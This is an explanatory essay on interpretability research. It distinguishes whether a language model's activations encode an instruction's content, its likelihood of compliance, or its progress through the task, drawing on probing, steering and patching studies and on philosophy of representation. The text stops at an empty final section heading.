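# What counts as a language model representing an instruction: content, intent to comply, or execution state

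## Three things an activation might say about an instruction

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude produce text by doing arithmetic on long vectors of numbers, and mechanistic interpretability researchers study those vectors to explain what the models do. Their papers often conclude that a model "represents" an instruction. That can mean that the vectors encode what the instruction says, whether the model is going to follow it, or how far the model has got in carrying it out. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another.

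Suppose a user types "Name ten fish, one per line, and never mention salmon," and someone stops the model at the end of the sixth line. We can ask what the user requested, whether the finished list will follow the instruction, and how far through the list the model is. The answer to each question can change without changing the other two.

Replacing "salmon" with "trout" in the prompt changes only the content of the instruction. The six fish so far are cod, tuna, herring, eel, pike and carp, so the list is still at line six with nothing forbidden in it, and the model may well be just as likely to finish it properly.

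If the original prompt stays the same but the six fish are trout, char, grayling, whitefish, cisco and taimen, the model is probably more likely to slip and write "salmon" on line seven, because all six belong to the salmon family. The user's request hasn't changed, and neither has the line the model has reached. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) describes a similar problem in longer conversations, a gap between a model's ability to recall a constraint and its adherence to it.

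Finally, an activation might represent the execution state, meaning what the model has done, what it is doing and what remains. This state is different if we stop the model at line three instead of line six, but the request is the same. If the model never fails at requests of this kind, the finished list will also satisfy the request in both cases.

### From prompt to activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One of Meta's Llama models splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, which a stack of layers then revises one layer at a time. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The fish prompt has roughly thirteen tokens, so a model with 32 layers computes a little over 400 activations for it. Any claim that the model represents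 the instruction has to be about some of those activations.

Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and a small feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the vector already at that position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Information that an early layer writes can therefore stay available to later layers, which may or may not use it.

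Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that an attention head at a given position reads only from that position and earlier ones, a restriction called causal masking. In the fish example, the activation at "ten" therefore cannot depend on the later word "salmon", and the activation at "salmon" cannot depend on anything in the reply. Every activation over the prompt is the same whether the model has reached line three or line six, and whether it follows the instruction or breaks it. A prompt activation can hold the content of the instruction, and it may hold something that helps to forecast compliance, but it cannot hold a record of progress, which has to be looked for in the response tokens.

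Chat models wrap the user's text in a template, so a few tokens that the user never sees usually come between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. These tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Their number varies from model to model, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the best position to read can vary with it. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, distinguish the last token of the instruction from the last token of the whole prompt. These are different positions when an instruction such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym" comes before the adjective itself. At the end of the instruction, the model has the task but no adjective to apply it to. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that the activations most useful for changing a model's behaviour come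 from positions where the model is about to produce or continue that behaviour. Two teams that read the same prompt at different tokens may therefore be studying different things.

At the last position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampled decoding draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which a temperature setting τ sharpens or flattens by making the probability of a token with score s proportional to e^(s/τ). In both cases, the chosen token is added to the text and the model runs again to produce the next one.

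Whether a model will comply depends partly on the decoding method. Suppose "salmon" has a 2% chance at the start of every line (an invented figure). Greedy decoding will never write it as long as some other fish is more probable. Sampling from the end of line six, with four lines to go, avoids it about 92% of the time (0.98 to the fourth power). The activations at the end of line six are identical in both cases, but only greedy decoding guarantees compliance. Sampling from the end of line three, with seven lines to go, avoids "salmon" about 87% of the time. Progress and compliance can vary independently, but they often change together, so a measurement of one can be mistaken for a measurement of the other.

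Sampling also limits what anyone can predict from the prompt. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) points out that response length varies when the same prompt runs again, so a predictor that reads only the prompt cannot account for that variation. The same holds for the fish example. From the prompt alone, the best possible forecast is a probability of compliance, because the model has not yet sampled the word "salmon" on line eight. Greedy decoding removes this randomness in principle, but commercial services can return different answers even at temperature zero, as the AI company Thinking Machines reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

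Causal masking also means that an activation depends on the tokens so far, regardless of who wrote them. Merzouk and colleagues rely on this when they feed finished responses back through a model in a single pass and recover the same activations that the model computed while writing. A researcher can also feed in a supplied response, which is a text the model didn't write, such as a list of six fish like the salmon family list above, and study the resulting activations.

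### Probes, steering vectors and patching

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds the results. To build one for the fish example, a researcher would collect activations from many runs, label each run by whether "salmon" eventually appeared, and fit the weights to the labels.

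A common measure of a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen run that obeyed the instruction higher than a randomly chosen run that did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC on new examples shows that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than this, since the probe may have detected something that merely accompanies the property, and later layers may never use the information.

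Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the model's behaviour. The researcher adds a vector v, multiplied by a chosen strength α, to the activations h while the model writes, so that h becomes h + αv. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not. If the model stops including salmon in its lists when the vector is added, the vector has a causal effect on what the model writes, but the test doesn't show how that effect arises. The vector may shift several features at once, and the result doesn't show that the model relies on the same direction without the added vector.

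Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves an activation. The model then processes "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of its own. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the copied activation was enough to cause the change.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a positive result is evidence only about what differs between the two prompts. Patching between "never mention salmon" and "never mention trout" could show where the model represents the fish, but not which parts handle "never", because both prompts contain it. Patching an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching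 in the other direction tests whether it is necessary, and an activation can pass one test but fail the other.

### What depends on the answer

Engineers would like to build things on top of these findings, and different products need different claims to be true.

A developer could store a library of instruction vectors and combine them as needed. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) computes a separate steering vector for each of a set of instructions about format and language, and finds that the vectors raise adherence even when the prompt contains no written instruction. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) includes a baseline that adds such vectors together. For the library to work, each vector must represent the content of its instruction in a form that the model acts on. If the vectors represented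 only a general readiness to do as the user says, the one for "never mention salmon" would be interchangeable with the one for "write in Urdu".

A compliance monitor has to predict what the model will do, not just recognise what the user wants, because the model can follow an instruction in one run and break it in another. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trains probes on the tokens of the prompt to give early warning that a model will refuse a question or break a required output format. But a probe that reads only the prompt gives the same score to two runs of the fish prompt, even if one goes wrong on line eight, because causal masking stops later tokens from affecting the prompt's activations. To catch an individual failure, a monitor has to keep reading as the model works. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), probes predict round by round whether an AI agent's attempt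 at a task will fail, so that the operator can stop it early.

Such a monitor does not need the stronger claim, which researchers sometimes make, that the activation holds an intent to comply. An intent to comply is a state that determines whether the model will act on the instruction and then guides the response. An activation can predict compliance without causing it. But anyone who hopes to switch compliance on or off by intervening on the activation needs evidence that it has a causal effect, and forecasts alone cannot provide that.

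A progress monitor would show a user or a supervising program how much of a long job remains. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trains probes to sort each point in a model's written reasoning into one of ten stages from start to finish. These probes predict position in the text, which is easier to label than work done but can differ from it. Suppose the model writes "cod" on line two and again on line five. By the end of line six, it has filled six of its ten lines but named only five different fish. A probe that counts lines would put it six-tenths of the way through, whereas a representation of execution state would have to encode that five fish are still missing.

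## What it takes for an activation to represent something

Machine learning researchers often call any activation a representation, and in that sense every model represents every instruction it reads. Explanations of behaviour need a stricter sense. Suppose a model asked to list ten different fish writes "cod" twice and stops after ten lines, and someone explains this by saying that the model lost count. The explanation is true only if some activation stood for the count, the model used that activation, and it was wrong. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a condition for each of these three claims and a way to test it.

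### Harding's three conditions

Harding takes three conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property if the activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information to perform some task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition.

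Researchers train a probe to test whether an activation h carries information about a property Z. Harding measures this information as I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before observing h, and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss (its average penalty for confident mistakes) cannot fall below H(Z|h), so the activation carries at least H(Z) minus that loss. If the user forbids salmon in half of a set of prompts and trout in the other half, the initial uncertainty is one bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.1 bits would then show that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about which fish the user forbade.

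Harding tests whether a model uses information about a property with an intervention called "ablate". The researcher alters an activation so that probes become less certain of the property, then checks whether the model's output gets worse in the way expected from losing that information. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" has to choose between "is" and "are". If it gave "is" a 99% probability before the intervention and gives the two words equal probability afterwards, it was using the information that the subject is singular. If it instead gives "was" 99%, the output may score worse on the task, but the change has nothing to do with singular and plural. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use an activation, so Harding requires the uncertainty to rise for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers.

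To test for misrepresentation, the researcher moves the activation towards the true value and checks whether the output improves. In one of Harding's examples, the model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

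Both interventions must leave the activation's information about other properties intact. Harding calls this the control condition, and checks it by training probes for the other properties and confirming that their outputs barely change. No one can train a probe for every property, so researchers control for the ones that appear in rival explanations. For instructions, this means changing an activation's information about compliance without changing its information about content or progress.

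Not everyone accepts the whole list. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats the possibility of error as a standard that a theory of representation must meet, not as something that determines what a given state represents. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the error condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success in a particular domain. It also criticizes Harding for tying representation to a task, which makes the resulting claims less general.

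For instructions, tying representation to a task seems worthwhile despite the drawbacks. A model could use information about "never mention salmon" when the user asks "What did I tell you to avoid?" but not while writing the list. Saying only "The model represents the instruction" would hide that difference. The error condition is also useful, because content, compliance and progress can each go wrong in a different way.

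### Exact definitions

Let x be the prompt, y a complete response, and y₁…yₜ the first t tokens of that response.

The content of the instruction, c = C(x), depends only on the prompt x. It defines a test S(c, y), which equals 1 if the response y satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise.

Compliance propensity is p(x) = P(S(c, Y) = 1 | x), where Y is a response the model generates from x under fixed decoding settings. If 87 of 100 sampled lists contain ten fish and no salmon, the estimate of p(x) is 0.87. This number reflects everything that affects the outcome, including competence and luck. Even without the instruction "never mention salmon", a model would leave salmon out of some of its lists.

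Execution state is eₜ = E(c, y₁…yₜ), a function of the instruction's content and the response tokens so far. If a response has listed six different fish, four remain if the request was for ten, and fourteen if it was for twenty. Execution state doesn't depend on who wrote the tokens, so a response supplied to the model has the same execution state as if the model had written it.

Intent is a hypothesis about how the model works inside, so it has no such formula. The hypothesis is that some feature of the activations determines whether the model acts on the instruction and then shapes the response to fit the content. Changing that feature, with content and competence held fixed, should change whether the model complies. An intent would affect compliance propensity, so the two can't be the same. Two prompts could both have p(x) = 0.5, and so get the same score from a perfect forecaster, for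 different reasons. With one, the model tries to follow the instruction every time and fails in half of its attempts. With the other, it ignores the instruction and satisfies it by chance half of the time.

### How each reading could be wrong

A model makes an error about content when it misreads the instruction. For example, a user forbids salmon in a list, but the activation encodes "trout" as the forbidden fish, so the model leaves out trout and includes salmon. Changing the activation from "trout" to "salmon" should correct the list. Salmon appearing in the list isn't enough to establish this error, because a model can encode the right fish as forbidden and still write its name.

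A representation of execution state is wrong if it miscounts how much of the instruction the model has completed. In the list with two cods, the model has written ten lines but named only nine of the ten different fish it needs. If the activation at the end of line ten encodes "none missing", the model stops too early, and changing the activation to encode "one missing" should make it write an eleventh line with a new fish. If the change has no effect, the model was probably using something else to decide when to stop, such as the number of lines.

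An activation that represented compliance propensity could be miscalibrated. Harding's framework allows the true value of a property to be a probability, so an activation that encodes a 0.9 probability of compliance is wrong if the model complies in only half of its runs. The use condition is harder to meet. A model might use a forecast of its own success to answer "Can you do this reliably?" or to decide whether to warn the user. Ablating the forecast should then make those answers or decisions worse without changing the lists. If nothing gets worse, the researcher can use the activation to predict compliance but has no evidence that the model represents its propensity to comply.

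Harding's test for error doesn't fit intent, because it compares an activation with a fact about the input, whereas an intent sets a standard for the output. Suppose an activation carries an intent to avoid salmon, but the model writes "salmon" on line eight of a list. The mistake is in the list. Changing the activation to match the list would replace the intent to avoid salmon with an intent to include it, or with no intent at all, and would make the output worse.

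### Direction of fit

Philosophers explain this difference with an example from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. The men differ in how they deal with a mismatch, as Michael Thompson explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998). If the basket contains margarine and the list has butter, the detective corrects his list and the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Frost (2012) links it to Anscombe's distinction between mistakes in judgement, like the detective's, and mistakes in performance, like the shopper's.

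A forecast of compliance is like the detective's list, since it should change if the model turns out to behave differently, while an intent is like the shopper's. The words "this list contains no salmon" could express either one, so recovering them from an activation with a probe doesn't establish which it represents. Chalmers makes the same point about AI systems in general, arguing that to know what a system will do, we need to know whether it holds a proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition. A researcher could test for the difference by supplying a partial response with "salmon" on line four. A forecast should change to register the salmon, whereas an intent should persist and might lead the model to apologise and start again.

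The vocabulary for such states comes largely from *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995). Millikan calls a representation directive when its function is to guide whatever uses it towards making it true, as a blueprint guides a builder. A directive representation can often go unfulfilled and still be directive. She points out that most human desires may go unfulfilled, and that some, like the desire to square the circle, can't be fulfilled. So a model that sometimes writes "salmon" could still have an intent to avoid the word.

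But causing an outcome is not enough to represent it. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, compares two kinds of neural activity. A motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract in only one way. Activity in the premotor cortex can bring about grasping through different movements, depending on where the hand starts and the object's shape. Ward calls the motor neuron's firing a trigger and counts only the premotor activity as a representation, because it helps explain how the outcome stays the same while the behaviour varies. She also requires the activity's contribution to be specific to the outcome. The brain states that keep a person balanced help with throwing a ball, but they do not represent "throw the ball".

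Ward's account suggests a test for intent in language models. An activation that only lowers the score of the token "salmon" is a trigger. An intent to avoid salmon should also keep "sockeye" out of the list and, if the task is to write a dinner menu, lead the model to choose a different main course. An activation that the model needs for fluent English would fail the specificity requirement, even though damaging it would ruin the list. Ward concedes that it is hard to say how finely to count behaviours, since a heartbeat at 80 beats per minute and one at 90 could count as two different behaviours. This is harder still for language models because almost any two responses differ in some token, so a researcher who applies the test should decide beforehand which differences count.

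Some representations may describe and direct at once. Millikan calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in Doctor Dolittle. A hen's food call describes the situation (there is food here) and directs her chicks (come and eat), and the chicks do not have to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat before they act. Millikan thinks human intentions are probably similar. A person's settled plan to be in Leeds on Friday guides what she does, and she can also use it as a fact about where she will be when someone invites her to lunch that day.

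An execution state could easily be both descriptive and directive. "One fish still missing" describes the list and also directs the model to keep writing. An intent to comply might also have both roles, in which case a probe could predict compliance from the same activation that produces it. The prediction alone would not show that the activation has both roles, because a purely descriptive state would support it equally well. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if theories like Millikan's, which derive content from function, treat simple representations as pushmi-pullyu (both descriptive and directive), they have to treat all representations that way. If he is right, the label cannot distinguish states that amount to intent from other representations, and researchers have to test what each state does.

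### The argument that there is only one state

Millikan wrote about people and animals, but her account provides most of an argument against separating content from intent in language models.

1. Developers train chat models by rewarding responses that satisfy instructions. They do not reward an activation for encoding an instruction accurately, except through the responses it leads to.
2. The activations that encode instructions therefore have the function of producing responses that satisfy them. By Millikan's definition, they are directive.
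3. In training, receiving an instruction and following it nearly always go together. A further state that settled whether to follow would have had no work to do, so training had no reason to create one.
4. Content never occurs without an attitude. In Millikan's words, "content is an aspect of attitude", so there is no neutral record of the instruction for an intent to be added to.
5. Encoding an instruction and being disposed to follow it are therefore the same state, and anyone who looks for a separate intent will not find it.

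Millikan's account of strict orders makes the claim about training more plausible. She argues that a sentence such as "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" has the function of putting an intention directly into the hearer, without the hearer first deciding whether to comply. A chat model might process every instruction this way. She also suggests that evolving a second representation would have been unnecessary where one could serve both purposes, and the same might be true of training.

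The premise that instructions and compliance nearly always go together is the easiest to attack. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and to translate or summarise text that contains instructions addressed to someone else, so a state that separates "follow this" from "do not follow this" would be useful to a model. The premise about function leaves out most of a model's training. Before any instruction training, the model learned to predict ordinary text, in which people quote orders, argue with them and forget them. Encoding an order helped it to predict what came next, which was often not obedience. Harding notes more generally that models pass through several stages of training with different objectives, and that it is unclear which of them should determine an activation's function.

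The premise that content always comes with some attitude is compatible with separate states for content and intent. The attitude need not always be the same, since a model could hold an instruction as something to carry out or as something to report. The argument also covers only content and intent. Compliance propensity still depends on competence and sampling, and execution state still changes as the response grows.

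If representing an instruction's content and being disposed to follow it are a single state, any intervention that weakens the disposition should also make the content harder for probes to recover. When the model fails to follow an instruction, the cause should be a misreading, a lack of competence or an unlucky sample. Experiments could contradict this by finding an intervention that stops the model from following many different instructions while probes for content give the same readings as before and the model can still repeat what it was told.

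Harding also allows that there may be no fact about which of two properties an activation represents, if training has tied them so closely that no one can change the information about one without changing the other. Before accepting that conclusion, researchers should test prompts where one property occurs without the other. One common method of erasing a property removes only what linear probes can read, and Harding points out that a nonlinear probe can still recover the property afterwards. The method can also disturb a second property if the directions that encode the two overlap. An experiment may therefore fail to separate content from intent because of the erasure method, even if the model represents them separately.

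### The objection that next-token predictors have no intentions

Some philosophers and linguists would reject talk of intent whatever the experiments found, because they think a language model predicts the next token and that speaking of its intentions mistakes it for a person. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known statement of this view from 2021, in which the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues wrote that text from a language model "is not grounded in communicative intent". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues about meaning from a similar premise, that words often need a speaker's intention to settle what they refer to. This intention can be implicit, so the speaker may be unable to put it into words.

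Grzankowski and colleagues find two arguments behind such objections. The first is that next-token prediction already explains everything the model writes, so there is no need to attribute intentions to it. The second is that only a speaker who has lived among other speakers and had to work out what they meant could have intentions of this kind, and the model has no such history.

In reply to the claim that explaining a model's behaviour by its intent is superfluous, they point out that we normally still explain a person's behaviour by what she wanted, even if it can also be explained by her neurons. Next-token prediction also covers many kinds of task, since continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a problem in logic. We can therefore predict very little from knowing that a model predicts tokens, and we cannot tell whether its next list will contain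 salmon. A claim about intent implies predictions that could turn out to be false, for example that the same state will keep salmon out of a list, a menu and a short story.

The functional reply is that intent is defined by a role, which a mechanism can play without being conscious or meaning anything by its words. Chalmers suggests speaking of goals in this weak sense, in which even a thermostat aims at 70 degrees. This sense may seem too broad, since it would give an intention to every device with a set point. Ward's requirement is stricter, because the state must reach the same outcome through different behaviours.

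It is less clear how much theories of mind support the functional reply. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many accounts of belief and desire, including some functionalist ones, apply to language agents, which are programs built around a language model. But its case relies partly on these agents storing their beliefs and plans as English text that their designers meant to function as beliefs and plans, so it tells us little about activations. The paper also grants that a psychofunctionalist, who takes the relevant roles from the science of human minds, might not accept the conclusion.

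*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical and finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency people attribute to them. It considers a proposal to apply Millikan's theory to the words models produce, and objects that even if the theory gives those words meaning, it doesn't settle whether the model does anything intentionally. A defender of the functional reply can accept this, but "intent" then means much less than most readers will assume, and researchers who use the word should say so.

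The claim of superfluity would gain support if each instruction had its own narrow triggers, one lowering the score of "salmon" and another raising the scores of Urdu letters, with nothing in common that predicted or controlled compliance. It would lose support if researchers used a few instructions to identify a state, then showed that changing that state altered compliance with quite different instructions, through different words and with the content intact. Isolated failures are weak evidence either way. Models have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because, as Grzankowski and colleagues explain, they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. A model that breaks the instruction "use no word with three r's" may therefore still have been disposed to follow it.

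According to the argument from history, a model's intentions depend on its past, so one model could have intentions while another with identical activations has none. Measuring activations can't settle whether this argument is correct. If it is, researchers should call the state something other than an intention, but they could still test whether a model has that state and what happens when they change it.

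## Representing what an instruction says

An activation that encodes an instruction's content should work in its place. Bigoulaeva and colleagues test this by deleting the instruction from a prompt, inserting an activation that the model computed while processing it, and checking whether the right answer becomes more likely. They call these activations instruction vectors.

### Instruction vectors in OLMo-2

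The experiments use OLMo-2, in its 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter sizes, because its developers released a copy from each stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. The second copy has also gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. The third has then gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two responses.

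Four of the eight tasks form two pairs, and the tasks in each pair use the same queries. Given the adjective "cold", one instruction asks for the comparative ("colder") and the other for the antonym ("hot"). Given an animal, one instruction asks for its typical colour and the other asks whether it can fly. Any difference in the answers within a pair must therefore come from the instruction. The researchers also check that the models give the right kind of answer, even if it is wrong, since a model that can't do a task may not represent its instruction in the usual way. Most models pass this check on most tasks.

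The patching then takes four steps:

1. The model processes the antonym instruction followed by "cold", and the researchers save the activation at the instruction's last token, a full stop, at every layer.
2. The model processes a filler token followed by "cold", with no instruction. The researchers note where "hot" ranks among the possible next tokens.
3. The model processes the filler and "cold" again, but this time the researchers overwrite the filler's activation at one layer with the saved activation from that layer.
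4. The researchers note how far "hot" has climbed.

They measure the climb mainly in reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third, and so on.

The gains are small and cluster in a few layers, which differ from task to task. The largest average gain is 0.17, for the 1-billion-parameter base model on judging whether an animal can fly. That is equivalent to moving the answer from far down the list to sixth place. Two other tasks, counting objects and interpreting indirect answers, show almost no gain in rank. So the activation at the full stop contains some of what the model needs to carry out the instruction, but usually not enough to produce the answer.

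Patching two layers at once can help more than the sum of their separate effects. In that best case, the layers are 4 and 8. Neither layer alone is among the ten best settings, and the tenth gains only 0.05, so the pair gains much more than the two layers' separate gains combined. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this superadditivity and conclude that the layers interact nonlinearly. One possible reason is that the filler comes first in the patched prompt, so after layer 4 its activation develops without access to the instruction's other words. Patching layer 8 as well would supply the missing information.

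The effect is less general than claimed. In the 1-billion SFT model, patching layer 3 alone gains 0.14 on antonyms, as much as the best pair. The significance tests also include "pairs" made of the same layer twice. For such a pair, the combined effect can equal or exceed the sum of the individual effects only if patching the layer has no effect or a harmful one. The tests are still overwhelmingly significant for layer 3 paired with itself, so they probably don't measure what the text describes. The individual cases are better evidence, and they show that patching one layer at a time can make an important layer look unimportant.

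To test whether the activations distinguish the tasks, the researchers had ChatGPT write 200 paraphrases of each instruction and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token. The probe identifies the task with over 98% accuracy, even in the base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The largest gain from patching also occurs in a base model. A base model may follow some simple instructions, but its activations would separate the tasks whether or not it was ready to follow them. The probe result therefore supports the claim that the activations represent the instruction's content, but leaves compliance propensity and intent open.

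According to Bigoulaeva and colleagues, training makes the instruction vector act as a "circuit selector". A circuit is a group of components that work together on a task, and the vector would determine which circuits process the query. To look for this, they trace routes from each prompt token to the output of the 1-billion-parameter models. At each attention head they follow only the position that receives the most attention, and they keep routes that would put the right answer in the top 100 predictions. More routes usually start from the instruction's last token than from any other. The exception is the instruction about flying, which has a second sentence telling the model to print "yes" or "no". Most of its routes start from the full stop after the first sentence, where the request is already complete.

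For three of the four paired tasks, the heads on these routes are nearly the same in the first two layers and diverge later. We would expect this if shared components built the vector and the vector then selected a circuit. But the tracing involves no intervention, and the later heads would also differ between tasks if something else selected them. Even if this account is right, it describes how a model carries out one task instead of another. To connect the vector with intent, an experiment would have to include runs where the model understands the instruction but does not act on it.

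### Before the query or just before the answer

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that models process an instruction "eagerly", before they process the query. Causal masking already prevents the query from affecting the activation at the instruction's last token, so the experiment's new finding is that this activation is useful.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, seem to find the opposite. When a prompt demonstrates a task through examples, the task's identity can be decoded throughout the prompt, but a state that can get the model to do the task appears only just before the answer. They give Gemma 3 models a series of examples, such as "Q: hot A: cold", followed by a new question and a final "A:". The activation at the last colon is a task vector, and patching it into a prompt with no examples often lets the model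 do the task. For most tasks, accuracy is close to zero when they instead patch in activations from the "Q", the colon after it, the line break or the "A", each at the matching token. Yet a linear probe can tell from any of these tokens, almost without error, which of 14 tasks the examples demonstrate, and it remains accurate on a subset of tasks that share vocabulary.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Li and colleagues count only exactly correct answers, so an answer that rose from hundredth place to sixth would not count. Their prompts also specify the task through examples, each of which adds evidence, while an instruction is fully stated by its full stop. Moving an activation from the colon before the query to the final colon partly restores the task, so the earlier position does contain something usable. Perhaps the model records the task early and later positions convert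 that record into a state that produces the answer. This is still a guess, because neither team ran both tests on the same prompts.

The later state can also represent only part of the task. When the examples apply a different operation to each of several words, the vector at the colon supports only the first operation. Vectors for the others form at the commas just before the model has to perform them. An activation that encodes "now translate" at the second comma depends on both the task in the prompt and how far the response has got, so it combines content and execution state.

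### Wording, meaning and operation

"The model encodes the content of the instruction" can mean three things. An activation might encode the wording, such as "state its antonym" rather than "give its opposite". It might encode the task's meaning, which stays the same across paraphrases, languages and formats. Or it might encode the operation, which is what the model has to do to produce the next piece of output. The operation can change even when the task's meaning doesn't. Given "hot", a model doing the antonym task writes "cold" in answer to an ordinary English question, "froid" if the answers are in French, and perhaps "(b)" if the question is multiple choice.

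The OLMo-2 study uses 200 paraphrases, so its probe can't just be recognising one exact sentence, but it could still rely on a few key words. Many ways of asking for an antonym contain "antonym" or "opposite", and the training and test paraphrases come from the same pool. Changing the format is a harder test than paraphrasing.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, apply that test to four Llama and Qwen models. Their prompts give examples of seven relations, including antonyms and causes with their effects, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, or multiple choice. They rank every attention head in two ways:

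- For the causal ranking, they patch a head's average output into prompts with scrambled examples and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes. Adding up the outputs of the top heads gives a function vector.
- For the meaning ranking, they measure whether a head's outputs are more alike when two prompts share a relation, whatever their formats. Adding up the outputs of the top heads gives a concept vector.

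The heads that best encode format-independent meaning are mostly not the ones that drive the answer. The top five heads on each measure don't overlap in any of the models, and the top twenty share between none and four. Function vectors for the same relation are almost at right angles when one is taken from open questions and the other from multiple choice. This makes sense if function vectors encode the operation, because writing "cold" and writing "(b)" are different operations.

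The difference shows in an ambiguous prompt that mixes examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French and ends with "salty". Without an added vector, the largest Llama model leans towards the French translation. Adding an antonym function vector taken from English questions makes "sweet" 56 percentage points more probable. A function vector taken from French questions instead makes the beginnings of French antonyms more probable, and one taken from multiple-choice questions makes an opening bracket 53 points more probable. The concept vector makes "sweet" 35 to 54 points more probable, whichever format it comes from.

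Concept vectors can affect behaviour, at least when the prompt already contains the relation, but they do very little when the prompt has no examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that is already there. They leave open whether the concept heads normally pass information to the function heads or form a backup that the model rarely uses. The format-independent meaning can be decoded, but until someone settles that question, it doesn't clearly meet Harding's condition that the model use it.

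The operation may itself have parts. In *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) take a model's activation when a query comes with an instruction or examples, subtract its activation for the query alone, and average the difference over 256 queries. For a prompt that asks whether a review is positive or negative, they split the resulting vector into a part that favours both permitted answers over all other words, a part that favours the correct answer over the wrong one, and a remainder. In two tasks with two permitted answers each, adding either of the first two parts alone has roughly the intended effect on the scores.

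Some of this is true by construction, because the parts are built from the vectors that the model's final step uses to score those answers. The distinction still helps separate an instruction's content from the model's competence at following it. A model that calls a glowing review "negative" has picked up which answers the instruction permits but chosen the wrong one.

### The same task from instructions and from examples

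Most evidence on function and task vectors comes from prompts with examples, and a written instruction may not lead to the same internal state. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compute function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, adding such a vector raises accuracy on queries with no instruction or examples from under 20% to over 50%. These vectors therefore encode an operation the model can carry out, not only a description of the task.

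The researchers then compare the 20 attention heads that matter most for instructions with the 20 that matter most for examples. The two sets share seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion ones. Two random sets of 20 from the roughly 1,000 heads in the larger models would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is greater than chance, but most of the heads differ. Adding both vectors usually works better than adding either one, but in some models adding the same vector twice works about as well. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt activate partly overlapping mechanisms, and they acknowledge that another method might still find a common representation. The results about timing and format from Li and colleagues and Opiełka and colleagues therefore may not carry over to instructions unchanged.

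The comparison also helps to explain what base models lack. Function vectors extracted from OLMo-2 work better after SFT than in the base model, and better still after DPO. But when Davidson and colleagues add a trained model's instruction vector to the base model it was trained from, accuracy comes close to the trained model's level in three cases, though not in the Llama 3.2 models. Those three base models can evidently perform the operation once they have the vector. Training seems to improve a model's ability to form the vector from the written instruction, and a base model could tell instructions apart without having that ability.

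### Recovering a whole set of instructions

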